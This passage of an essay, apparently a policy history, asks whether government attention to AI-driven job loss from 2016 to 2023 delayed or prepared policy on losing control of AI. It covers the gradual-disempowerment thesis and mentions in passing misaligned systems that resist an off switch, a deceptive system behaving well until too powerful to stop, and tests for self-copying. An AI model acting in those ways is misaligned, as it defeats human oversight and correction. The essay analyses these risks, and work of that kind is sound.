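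The existing tools were also not guaranteed to work well. By the White House's own account, job-search assistance typically gets people back to work one or two weeks sooner, which is useful but not much help to someone whose occupation has disappeared. Lyons called the whole area of policy "nascent" and thought that larger ideas, such as the basic income that Finland had just begun testing, needed trials before any government relied on them.

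### Germany's labour ministry and "Work 4.0"

In Germany, the labour ministry ran the discussion itself. On 22 April 2015 the minister, Andrea Nahles, presented the *Green Paper Work 4.0* (Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs, 2015), which opened a public and technical dialogue about the future of work. The name deliberately echoed "Industry 4.0", the German term for the digital transformation of manufacturing. LSE's *How to shape the future of work* describes the ministry's project as a supplement to the Industry 4.0 debate. The ministry planned the paper to start with broad trends, move on to areas where the government might act, and finish with particular institutions of the welfare state.

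Over 18 months, the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs took written responses from unions, businesses and associations, held specialist workshops and commissioned academic studies. It also met the public, partly through a travelling film festival called "Futurale". The resulting *Re-imaging work white paper*, which describes this process, came out in November 2016, between the two White House reports.

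The Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs' programme for the closing conference, *Arbeiten 4.0* (2016), lists a speech by Nahles on "new social compromises" for the world of work. She then appeared with Ingo Kramer, who led the employers' confederation, and Jörg Hofmann of the metalworkers' union IG Metall. The next panel, "No end of work in sight", was about training. The ministry, like Furman, seems to have doubted that machines would bring lasting mass unemployment, and it made training central to its answer. Employers also had reason to support training. According to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, Kramer thought German firms could exploit the new technologies only if they had qualified workers.

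The measures that followed were typical of a labour ministry. By 2018, according to Job Market Monitor's *Digital technologies could have a disruptive effect on future jobs* (2018), the German government was developing a national strategy for lifelong learning and discussing wider social insurance for the self-employed. It was also preparing a legal right to return from part-time to full-time work, a measure that had little to do with automation. French advisers held up the German platform as an example in *AI for Humanity*, a report on AI strategy for the French government.

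The German case supports the institutional explanation because a labour ministry with its own staff and partners turned a vague worry about digital technology into a programme of legislation. It is much weaker evidence about why loss of control got so little attention, since nobody would expect a labour ministry to study superintelligence. Better evidence would be another German ministry that considered the danger and dropped it because it fell outside its remit, but "Work 4.0" contains no such example.

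Governments could also take the economic question to international bodies. The council noted in October 2016 that the economic impacts of AI had already come up at the United Nations, the G7 and the OECD. The State Department expected to watch privacy, the safety of autonomous vehicles, and long-term employment as international issues, but did not list general AI. Economists were also familiar with these bodies. Furman had handled the Council of Economic Advisers' dealings with the OECD in the 1990s and had led an American delegation there when he was about 26.

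### Matheny and Mnuchin

Some officials did engage with AI safety, although no ministry was responsible for it. The obvious example is Ed Felten's workshop in Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists speakers from the National Security Council and from two agencies that fund advanced research, DARPA for the military and IARPA for the intelligence services. IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, had once been a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (MIRI, 2016), so someone who knew the argument about superintelligence well was running an agency that funded AI research.

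Matheny's public position was closer to Dario Amodei's than to Bostrom's. In Nextgov's *This is Why the IARPA Director Doesn't Worry About Self-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he says he worries much less about the vengeful machines of the *Terminator* films than about "digital 'Flubber' scenarios". He meant badly engineered systems that cause chaos without malice, like the blob in the film *Flubber*. He may have seen the danger as an engineering problem because he ran a research agency and could fund engineering, or he may simply have believed it, and we can't tell which from a remark at a conference.

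Steven Mnuchin is a more awkward case for the institutional explanation. He became Treasury secretary in 2017, at the head of a department that had sat on the subcommittee the year before. On 24 March, Mike Allen of the news site Axios asked him about AI and the workforce. In the transcript that Boyle (2017), in *Treasury chief downplays AI impact on jobs*, published, Mnuchin answers that AI taking over American jobs is so far away that it is "not even on my radar screen". Allen suggested seven years, and Mnuchin said he thought it was "50 or 100 more years". (The headline in Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017) has "our radar screen", but Gizmodo Australia also transcribed it as "my".)

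Mnuchin's forecast may have been narrower than it sounds. According to Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017), he did not count self-driving cars as AI because he thought of them as ordinary computing that already existed. Fortune (2017) argued that he was talking about human-like general AI. If so, his forecast was not very different from the one the council had made in October, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers was harsh to compare it to denying climate change. Yet Mnuchin also told Axios that he was not worried at all about robots displacing people in the near future. Either way, he did not agree with the December report that the government needed to prepare.

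In March 2017 the Treasury, the Department of Labor, the training law and unemployment insurance were all still in place, and only the people in charge had changed. This fits Kingdon's account easily, because he counted a change of government as part of politics, but an account that fits so much is also hard to prove wrong. Mnuchin's answer contradicts the simpler idea that a risk gets attention once a ministry is responsible for it, unless one adds that somebody in the ministry has to care. Lyons saw another obstacle in the same period. The new president had not yet named a chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, a director of the White House science office or a chief technology officer. Holders of those three posts had been among the five people who signed the December report.

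## Whether the focus on jobs delayed or prepared later policy

The focus on job loss may have affected what governments could do once they started to worry about catastrophe. Years of discussing jobs may have drawn attention away from the risk of losing control of AI. They may instead have given governments people and habits that proved useful later, or they may have made no difference, because policy changed when AI systems improved.

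Few of the people involved seem to have addressed this question directly, so anyone weighing the three answers has to assemble the arguments from scattered remarks and the official record.

### The case for delay

The crowding-out argument is that attention to one risk reduces the attention given to another, because ministers can follow only a few issues at once and departments have a limited number of posts to fill. A government that used its AI meetings to discuss truck drivers' jobs would invite labour economists, who would recommend other labour economists for the next meeting. People worried about losing control of AI would not be invited and could only submit written comments.

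The council may have made matters worse by remarking, in the passage that MIRI reprinted, that machines escaping human control had "long been the subject of science fiction stories". A civil servant who then proposed hiring somebody to study the problem would have risked looking foolish.

Early choices of this kind may be hard to undo. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argued that AI policy was still flexible because it was new, but would become more rigid as public perceptions and interests settled around particular ways of describing the problem. Although they were not writing specifically about jobs, their argument explains how a few years of neglect could matter so much. If half a dozen officials had started learning in 2017 how to test whether a system resists correction, they would have had five years' practice by the time ChatGPT appeared.

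Ed Felten's career after the White House partly fits this account. The Pittsburgh safety workshop had been his idea, but when he returned to Princeton he told Princeton Alumni Weekly about a project to improve forecasts of which jobs automation would affect, and when. This is weak evidence, because Felten had doubted the "robot apocalypse" all along and probably would not have worked on it even with time to spare.

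Work on loss of control was also probably held back by a shortage of people whose job was to do it, rather than by a lack of attention. Two national leaders had at least heard the worry. According to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’*, Musk used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama to press for AI regulation. In 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, found that his speech did not immediately lead to any policy.

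### The case for preparation

A government needs people who understand AI to test a system for dangerous behaviour, but it can hire them for any reason. Finance and labour ministers, most of whom would never have read a paper on superintelligence, could accept job loss as a reason. In December 2016 the White House called for "aggressive policy action" to help people whom automation would hurt. Officials who accept that AI may have effects on that scale also accept that government should plan for them, so a second large effect should be easier to raise.

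Some of the institutions for AI policy did appear in these years. The Future of Life Institute complained in 2016 that the federal system was "woefully unprepared" for AI, and presented the new White House subcommittee as a response to this.

Terah Lyons, who had co-written the December jobs report, went on to run the Partnership on AI, which brings together technology companies, universities and civil society groups to agree on good practice. *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018), submitted to a House subcommittee, describes its first three working groups, which covered automation and labour, fairness and transparency, and safety-critical uses of AI such as healthcare and transport. The partnership worked on jobs and safety at the same time and does not seem to have had to choose between them. But it was not part of any government, and safety in hospitals and cars is a different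 concern from losing control of AI.

The weak point of this case is that it is hard to tell how much the jobs debate contributed. The White House formed its subcommittee and held its workshops because AI in general was advancing, months before anyone wrote the jobs report. If governments would have created the same bodies without the fear of job loss, that fear did not prepare them for later policy.

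### The case that it made no difference

The technology alone may explain the timing. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites polling showing that 58 percent of American adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months of its release. In early May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that the White House had called in the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss near-term and long-term risks with Vice President Kamala Harris, and that European lawmakers were speeding up negotiations on AI rules. By the end of the month, OpenAI's chief executive had testified before Congress.

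The documents of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, follow the same timetable. Kraus traced their first mention of AI to a 1982 address by the French president François Mitterrand, after which the subject almost disappeared until 2016. From 2016 to 2019 the group mostly praised AI's benefits and gave some attention to bias, privacy and security. In 2023 it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies building advanced systems. The code covers testing models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves.

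This case combines two claims, one of which could be true without the other. More capable systems could have determined when governments turned to catastrophic risk, while earlier work on jobs still affected how well they responded, because a government that has to respond suddenly must start with the staff it already has.

### What each case predicts

Governments probably had little ability to assess advanced models at the end of 2022. That is compatible with all three cases, which differ in their predictions about how governments came to lack this ability and what happened next.

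| Case | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Money or staff moved from loss of control to jobs; governments that wrote most about jobs responded latest in 2023 | Governments that cared less about jobs were just as unprepared; attention to both risks rose together |
| Preparation | The people and offices that dealt with catastrophic risk in 2023 had started out working on AI and jobs | Those offices were new, or had grown out of concerns other than jobs |
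| No difference | Governments with different histories turned at about the same time, and jobs work left no trace in what they did | The jobs debate produced staff, methods or laws that governments later used, or measurably held them back |

The claim that the focus on jobs delayed later policy is the hardest to test. Hardly any government had assigned money or staff to loss of control over AI before 2023, so there was little for work on jobs to displace. Evidence of delay would have to show that someone nearly created a team for loss of control and that work on jobs prevented it.

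### What the 2016 research plan asked for

The research plan published with the October report is the best official evidence that Washington did not simply dismiss loss of control as fiction. In it, NITRD proposed seven strategies, one of them devoted to safety and security, and gave several reasons why AI systems might be unsafe. For instance, a system that learns after its release may behave in ways its designers did not predict. People also find it hard to translate what they want into instructions for a computer, so a system may be given a goal that differs from what its programmer intended.

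For systems that might eventually rewrite their own software, NITRD asked for confinement and checks on behaviour, and also for research on value learning, in which a system works out what its users want, and on goals that provably survive when the system modifies itself. The request for proof is the most ambitious part. A system that can change any part of its program might also change the part that makes it safe, and NITRD wanted a mathematical guarantee that it could not. The plan's safety citations go beyond work on cleaning robots to include a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI.

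The plan recommended this research but did not fund it. NITRD called for "additional investments" in safety and security, but in the paragraph on self-modifying systems it gave no sum and named no agency to do the work. NITRD also encouraged research on building general AI, which it expected to need "a long-term, sustained research effort". It did not say how much of the work on either building general AI or controlling it should come first.

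The plan also shows what capacity the government had. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards, had tested search technology since 1992, with more than 250 groups taking part, and face recognition since 1993. These programmes made NIST good at measuring how well a machine did one specified task. That experience is useful, but a general-purpose model can do thousands of tasks, including some that nobody thought to test. NIST had gained this experience long before the Oxford estimate, so it did not come from the debate about jobs.

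The plan received less press than the main report, as the Computing Research Association noted (CRA, 2016), but it remained in use. NITRD published an update in 2019 under a different president. In March 2022 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, still quoted the original in a comment to the White House science office, agreeing with a passage that described building human values into AI systems as "an open research area" (GCRI, 2022). The plan had given outsiders official words to cite, which had some value, but it is less encouraging that those words still described unfinished work more than five years later.

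MIRI's verdict on the October report at the time, "very promising", should be read in the same way. Besides acknowledging the debate, the council had cited a MIRI paper on famous AI predictions. It had also suggested ways to watch for general AI, such as repeating surveys of experts, running prediction markets where forecasters stake money, and following trends in papers and patents. This was a good result for a small non-profit with an unpopular subject. It is evidence against a strong version of the claim that the focus on jobs delayed policy, since the people most likely to notice that jobs had displaced their concerns were pleased. But MIRI judged the report in the month it came out, three months before the administration that wrote it left office, so its verdict cannot show how much anyone did afterwards.

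### Britain, where bias came first

If attention to jobs caused the delay, a country that worried mainly about something else should have been better prepared. Britain nearly fits that description. Ritchie and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, date British concern about catastrophic risk to around 2012, when the London company DeepMind was starting to produce impressive results. Yet they found that people discussing regulation in the following years concentrated on bias and discrimination. In October 2016, the same month as the White House report, a House of Commons committee worried about biased systems and wanted careful scrutiny of AI tools, but thought regulation should wait for further study.

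In April 2018 a House of Lords committee discussed "a world without work" and superintelligent machines, but concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane". By 2021 the government's concerns included labour disruption, bias and lack of transparency. In July 2022 it asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". ChatGPT appeared four months later, and concern grew that this light-touch approach would not be enough.

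So Britain was not obviously better prepared for advanced models, although job loss had not dominated its debate about rules. A defender of the delay case could reply that bias did the crowding out instead. That may be so, but then the general preference for present harms over distant ones is to blame, and jobs have no special responsibility. (A history of regulation also gives little space to training schemes and employment policy, so it may make British interest in jobs look smaller than it was.)

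The British record gives some support to the view that the focus on jobs prepared later policy, though again the evidence comes mostly from outside the jobs debate. The government set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to encourage responsible uses of AI. The Lords committee proposed that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Ritchie and colleagues regard the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which 27 countries attended, as the eventual result of that idea. It is less clear whether the 2023 organisers took the idea from the Lords or thought of it themselves.

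Britain and the European Union also responded differently to the same technology. Britain created an institute to monitor the risks of advanced AI but did not regulate how companies develop the most capable models, whereas the EU did. Advances in AI may explain why both acted in 2023, but they cannot explain why they acted so differently. Earlier laws, offices and political habits presumably account for much of the difference.

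### Attention rose and then fell

The events of 2025 suggest that capability alone does not determine how much governments worry about AI. AI systems were better than they had been in 2023, yet Kraus found that the word "safety" did not appear in the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity. He attributed this mainly to the new Trump administration, but also to geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success.

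France had changed its position even earlier. Some months before ChatGPT, it proposed extending the EU's AI law to cover general-purpose models. About 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for those models. In between, a French company, Mistral, had started building them and had raised 105 million euros. Evidently some governments were moving toward regulation before ChatGPT, and some later retreated from it even as the technology kept improving.

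This weakens the claim about capability but doesn't show that the earlier focus on jobs mattered, since that focus had little to do with either Mistral or the American election. The same documents also fit poorly with the view that the focus on jobs delayed later policy. In 2024, when the G7 was still paying attention to AI's dangers, its ministers published a plan for AI in the workplace that repeatedly mentioned risks. In 2025 the group's main worries were power grids and people being left out of the technological revolution. If attention to workers crowded out attention to other dangers, one should fall as the other rises, but in these few documents they seem to have risen together. Experiments on individual readers would test crowding out better than a handful of communiqués can.

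### What the participants have said since

Jason Furman, who led the White House economists in 2016 and was one of the people who knew that year's White House reports best, has continued to discuss AI mainly in economic terms. Four years later, during the transition to the Biden administration, he told Will Knight of *Wired* that immigration was by far the most important part of AI policy, because so many of the best engineers came from abroad. He also repeated his earlier complaint that there was not enough AI. He opposed a single AI regulator and preferred to put experts into the agencies that already oversaw finance, road safety and housing, which was almost the opposite of creating a central office to assess advanced models.

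Furman has since become more worried about AI and work. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) wrote that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council of Economic Advisers did with about 35 when he ran it. He thinks AI could do 95 percent of his earlier job as a junior staff member there under President Clinton, when he wrote short memos and helped with forecasts and speeches. He fears that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" will keep people from facing what is happening in parts of the labour market. These views concern jobs in 2026, and he does not seem to have said in print whether the 2016 work on jobs helped or hindered policy on catastrophic risk.

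Obama came closer to a retrospective in a November 2023 interview with The Verge's podcast. According to TechTheLead's *Obama Admits ‘Naivety’ About People Becoming Coders to Escape Poverty*, he conceded that it had been somewhat naive, during his presidency, to believe that retraining people as coders would secure their future. Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs* quotes him as saying that the more he looked into AI, the more disruptive he expected it to be, and that people would have to think differently about jobs and the economy, including the length of the working week and job-based health insurance.

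Here Obama was doubting the remedy his officials had offered for job loss, but he was not expressing regret that they had focused on it. His doubt still bears on the argument that this focus prepared governments for later policy. If retraining was partly the wrong answer to automation, some of the planning in those years did not prepare governments well even for job loss.

### The quarrel over near-term and long-term concerns

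While officials were writing about jobs, academics were arguing about whether concern for present AI problems had to compete with concern for future ones. Most of the complaints were that future dangers drew attention away from present problems. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who thought that superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". People who believe the focus on jobs delayed later policy fear the reverse, but both sides assume that attention to one concern comes at the expense of the other.

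By the end of the decade, some researchers thought the argument over near-term versus long-term AI concerns was doing harm. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it was a mistake to see the two as disconnected, and that they had many links, so researchers working on one had good reasons to take the other seriously.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because they thought people who used them were mixing up four questions: how advanced the AI system is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Oren Etzioni, for example, had cited surveys of experts to show that superhuman AI was not close. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought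 the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to start work now.

The four questions show that the phrase "job loss" covers very different cases. A self-driving lorry that replaces a driver is a fairly modest system, and its effect is immediate and well understood. An economy with no need for human labour would require much more advanced machines, and its effects would be uncertain, enormous and probably permanent. By these measures it has more in common with superintelligence than with the lorry. Prunkl and Whittlestone's own examples of near-term concerns were privacy, bias, car accidents and autonomous weapons, so job loss was not central to the dispute. They worried that a simple split led researchers to neglect the cases in between, such as the lasting effects of systems only somewhat better than those of the day.

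Stix and Maas were more concerned with tactics. Stix coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI while the two were writing. They warned that if researchers competed for policymakers' attention as though one side's gain was the other's loss, officials might come to see them all as interest groups. They cited the public quarrels that split nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s as an example to avoid. The example they wanted researchers to follow was that of the scientists who united against missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

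Stix and Maas proposed what lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle on a practical step without agreeing on the reasons for it. Somebody worried about biased hiring software and somebody worried about superintelligence could both support independent testing of AI systems. This is plausible, but three historical cases that Stix and Maas chose themselves cannot show that unity usually works. No one in the debate measured whether attention to one concern reduced attention to another. Complaints about distraction had returned by May 2023, when Fortune reported fears that talk of superhuman machines was drawing attention away from practical safeguards.

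Stix and Maas expected job automation, like surveillance and military AI, to become more disruptive as systems grew more capable. They thought that leaving such problems unresolved could make society more vulnerable to the dangers of advanced AI. If they were right, a government that tracked automation closely in 2016 was already watching an early stage of a larger problem, whether or not its officials saw it that way.

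## The view that job loss and loss of control are one problem

Some researchers have since gone further than Stix and Maas and argued that the loss of work could itself lead to a loss of control. On this view, governments before 2023 were wrong to treat the two as alternatives, because people's work is a large part of what makes powerful institutions listen to them. (Both worries are old, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had voiced each of them by 1960.)

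*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument at length. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work people used to do in each.

### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions serve people mostly because they need them, and less because voters can remove a government or customers can boycott a company. Companies need staff and buyers, and states need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that the states' need helped to make them more responsive to their citizens. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, so a government that wants to be rich has had to care whether its people can work. No society has ever been without this protection, which makes it easy to overlook.

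AI could remove the dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complicated work. If machines can do nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply, there may be little other work for people to move into. A company that keeps its human staff will lose business to competitors that don't, and governments will face similar pressure from rival states.

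Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to respond to them. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which limits what even a dictator can do, but a government with automated forces would not face that limit. People also cannot count on one institution to restrain another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit lobbying for laws that will make them richer still. In the end, people might still vote and ministers might still sign laws, while machines drafted the laws, advised the ministers and ran the agencies.

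In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but decide very little. In the more extreme one, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to get food. The authors regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if nobody goes hungry, though a reader who cares mainly about survival may disagree.

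### A state that stops living on wages

Suppose a country taxes all income at 30 percent. At first, wages make up 60 percent of its national income, as in the United States. Then AI doubles national income, and wages fall to a tenth of the new total.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 200 | 400 |
| Wages | 120 | 40 |
| Income from capital, including AI | 80 | 360 |
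| Tax on wages | 36 | 12 |
| Tax on capital | 24 | 108 |
| Total tax revenue | 60 | 120 |

Suppose the government is considering a school programme that would cost $1.5 billion a year and raise wages by 5 percent. Before the change, wages would rise by $6 billion and the treasury would collect $1.8 billion of that, so the programme would more than pay for itself. Afterwards, wages would rise by only $2 billion and the treasury would collect $0.6 billion. The government could afford the programme more easily than before but would no longer have a financial reason to run it.

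Workers would also have less bargaining power. Before the change, a month-long general strike would have cost the treasury at least $3 billion in wage tax, or 5 percent of its annual revenue. Afterward, it would cost $1 billion, or less than 1 percent.

The government could pay all $60 billion of its extra revenue to its citizens. Workers, who used to keep $84 billion after tax, would then have $88 billion, with $28 billion from wages and $60 billion from the state. But more than two-thirds of that income would depend on a decision the government could reverse. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because redistribution solves the economic problem by making people rely more on the state at a time when the state needs them less.

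Some states already get much of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, reports that oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when the revenue of ordinary rich countries starts to look like that of oil states.

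### A switch that nobody wants to press

Bostrom described a system that resists its off switch. Researchers call such a system misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what people intended. In the imaginary country, every machine might do exactly what its owner asked, and the off switch would still work. But pressing it would stop the tax revenue and the payments to citizens, and any country that pressed it alone would fall behind its rivals. The research on interruptibility that Bostrom requested would have done little to help.

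Some researchers on catastrophic risk now include job loss in their account of how people might lose control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems, and includes a flowchart in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford to live. According to the paper, managing this risk would depend in large part on how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met. Labour ministries have long worked on such questions.

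Officials who wrote about jobs before 2023 could have recognized this kind of loss of control by asking what happens to a government when most of its people no longer earn much. They already had some of the relevant ideas. In its December 2016 report, the White House listed the decline in workers' bargaining power among other trends that are hard to separate from the effects of AI. The report did not discuss how AI might affect the bargaining power of citizens in general.

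Members of the European Parliament came closer to this view. In an October 2016 draft on Parltrack, a site that tracks the parliament's documents, they warned that robots could threaten the funding of social security and lead to inequality in "wealth and influence". But the law firm Dentons' summary of the resolution Parliament passed the following February lists lost driving jobs and emergency kill switches as separate items and doesn't connect them.

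Outside government, a few writers had made the connection before ChatGPT. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, argued that automation could make labour less valuable and so give elites less reason to accept democracy. The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* noted that most writing on automation was about economics, though the political effects might be more radical. The economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022) considered the extreme case, the "economic redundancy of labor", in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, a Brookings working paper. They concluded that as machines earn more, society should phase out work, beginning with people who are less productive and enjoy their jobs least. Anyone persuaded by *Gradual Disempowerment* would worry about how much influence those people would have once they stopped working.

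Officials would not have discovered the danger of Bostrom's machine by working on employment. The danger comes from how engineers train the machine, and it would be just as great in a country with full employment. Officials had to talk to AI researchers to find that problem, as they did in Pittsburgh.

### Using unrest to win a ban

If workers have leverage while the economy still needs them, they might use it to stop AI before that leverage is gone. Sterri and Skjelbred make such a proposal in *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They respond to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggested that people who want a lasting ban on advanced AI research should let accidents happen and use them to win support. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that this is ethically doubtful and that a useful accident might never come. People may dismiss a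 small accident as a fixable glitch, a very large one may come too late, and a deceptive system might behave well until it is too powerful to stop.

They think mass job loss would be harder to dismiss. Rapid automation would make workers angry, as it did the Luddites, and unions could bring in small businesses and other groups that usually ignore AI safety. Because unions can organise across borders, they might push many governments at once towards an enforceable ban on frontier research. Workers would support the ban to protect their jobs, and it would make humanity safer as a side effect.

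The plan depends on automation being fast. If it is slow, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that it might make sense in the short run to speed up automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labour protections and a basic income. They write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". By that logic, the wage insurance and retraining that the White House proposed in 2016 would have been counterproductive.

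This is a lot of harm to inflict for an uncertain benefit, and Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the strategy is "ethically dubious". Their defence is that society already allows firms to replace workers for profit. But a firm that replaces workers does not do it in order to make them angry. They also admit that the plan might fail if people found out about it, since few unions would trust allies who had helped to put their members out of work. (Publishing it in a journal can't have helped.)

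Anger over job loss might also fail to build support for an international ban. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that sudden unemployment could produce an authoritarian backlash, which would make a ban less likely. *What is Work For?* (2026) starts from the puzzle that workers who would gain from redistribution often vote for right-wing populists.

The most serious difficulty is timing, because AI could become dangerous before it replaces enough workers to start a revolt. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will pay for more capable models only if earlier ones make money, so automation should come first. This is possible, but they also observe that businesses have been slow to adopt AI even though current models could already do large parts of office work. If adoption lags behind capability, the unrest will lag too. If the unrest arrives after machines have taken over most of the work,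 unions will have as little leverage as the strikers who can cost the treasury only 1 percent of its revenue.

Still, the possibility of revolt is also a problem for *Gradual Disempowerment*. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps well before it does it, and thinks the resulting conflict could slow or reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, but they expect AI surveillance to make it less effective. History supports Jedlička on the early stages, when companies and states still need people, but his examples are weaker evidence about a time when they don't.

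### Votes, oil and pensions

The obvious objection is that people do not need to be useful to have rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, points out that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and could direct redistribution to those who lose their jobs. In the imaginary country, voters could insist on the school programme. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a vote matters only if officials, courts and police act on it, and that AI might replace those people. This reply describes a way political rights could fail without showing that they would.

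Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of AI-assisted seizures of power, made a more detailed objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argued that even if wages disappear, some people will still own the capital, and governments can tax whatever the machines earn. He thought a small group of people would probably hold extreme power, and he could not see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose control of machines that obeyed them. He guessed that a world in which everyone lost power to well-behaved AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

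The claim that the two fears are one problem is weaker if a few owners can still direct and stop the machines. In that case, most people would have lost their influence, but humanity would not have lost control of AI. The result would be terrible, and labour displacement would have helped cause it, but it would be closer to oligarchy than to what Bostrom feared.

In the comments on Davidson's notes, one of the paper's authors replied that owners can lose power while keeping their titles. British customs officers still collect revenue in the king's name, though he no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, and that Charles I was executed after trying to keep his.

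Davidson also responded to the shifted burden by suggesting that the state could give everyone a sum of money once, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so that nobody would depend on a new decision each year. The authors replied that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. A pensioner who loses her pension may starve because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, she has no wages to live on.

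Pensioners show that a group can keep its influence after it stops working. Most of them do not work, yet rich democracies treat them well. In *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice*, Van Parijs quotes writers who feared that the elderly had too much political power, including one who published an article called "Disfranchise the Old" in 1970. But pensioners live among workers who have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves, so we cannot infer from their treatment what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

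Oil states are a closer comparison, and they differ widely. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocratic rulers who had been in power since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea most people stayed extremely poor, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Norway did better than either country, but it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil.

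These cases are evidence against any claim that a state must neglect people whose work it does not need. They are less reassuring about AI, because a government with automated police might not fear revolt, and even Oman's oil industry needs some human workers. Norway's example suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they already exist when it arrives, which is a reason to strengthen them early.

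The argument also assumes that wages will collapse. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that even a mild preference for things made by people could keep labour's share of income high, however capable machines become. If so, workers would keep much of their leverage, and the argument would fail at its first step.

### What a wider view would have changed

Retraining helps a displaced driver find another job, which preserves some of his leverage as long as people do some jobs better than machines. But it does nothing to keep people in charge of the machines. The White House came closer to addressing this when it proposed stronger unions and more bargaining power, but a union's power also depends on employers needing its members.

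With a wider view, officials in 2016 might have asked the Treasury how it would raise money if wages fell to a tenth of national income, or asked the Pentagon which jobs should always be held by people who can refuse an order. They could also have started to collect figures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions it makes, and its role in drafting laws. None of this would have required believing in superintelligence, and the departments that would have done the work were already on the subcommittee.

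Asking better questions in 2016 would have required officials to take the end of most paid work seriously, a possibility the White House had set aside as speculative. The argument that job loss and loss of control are one problem is weak if AI displaces only a few million people, as officials then expected. Kulveit and colleagues also concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, so better questions might not have produced better policies. Still, if the argument is right, the officials who worried about jobs had found part of the problem but framed it too narrowly, as lost income and skills, and left out the power that people have because others need their work.

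## Was job loss the only large risk in official documents?

Officials wrote about work constantly, but few expected mass unemployment. Many worried at least as much about falling behind other countries, and some worried about autonomous weapons, surveillance or discrimination. A few wrote about general AI. Critics who think governments worried too narrowly about jobs assume that job loss was the main danger in official thinking, which the documents only partly support.

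By the end of 2022, 68 countries had published a national AI strategy, according to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026).

### Eight plans from 2017 to 2021

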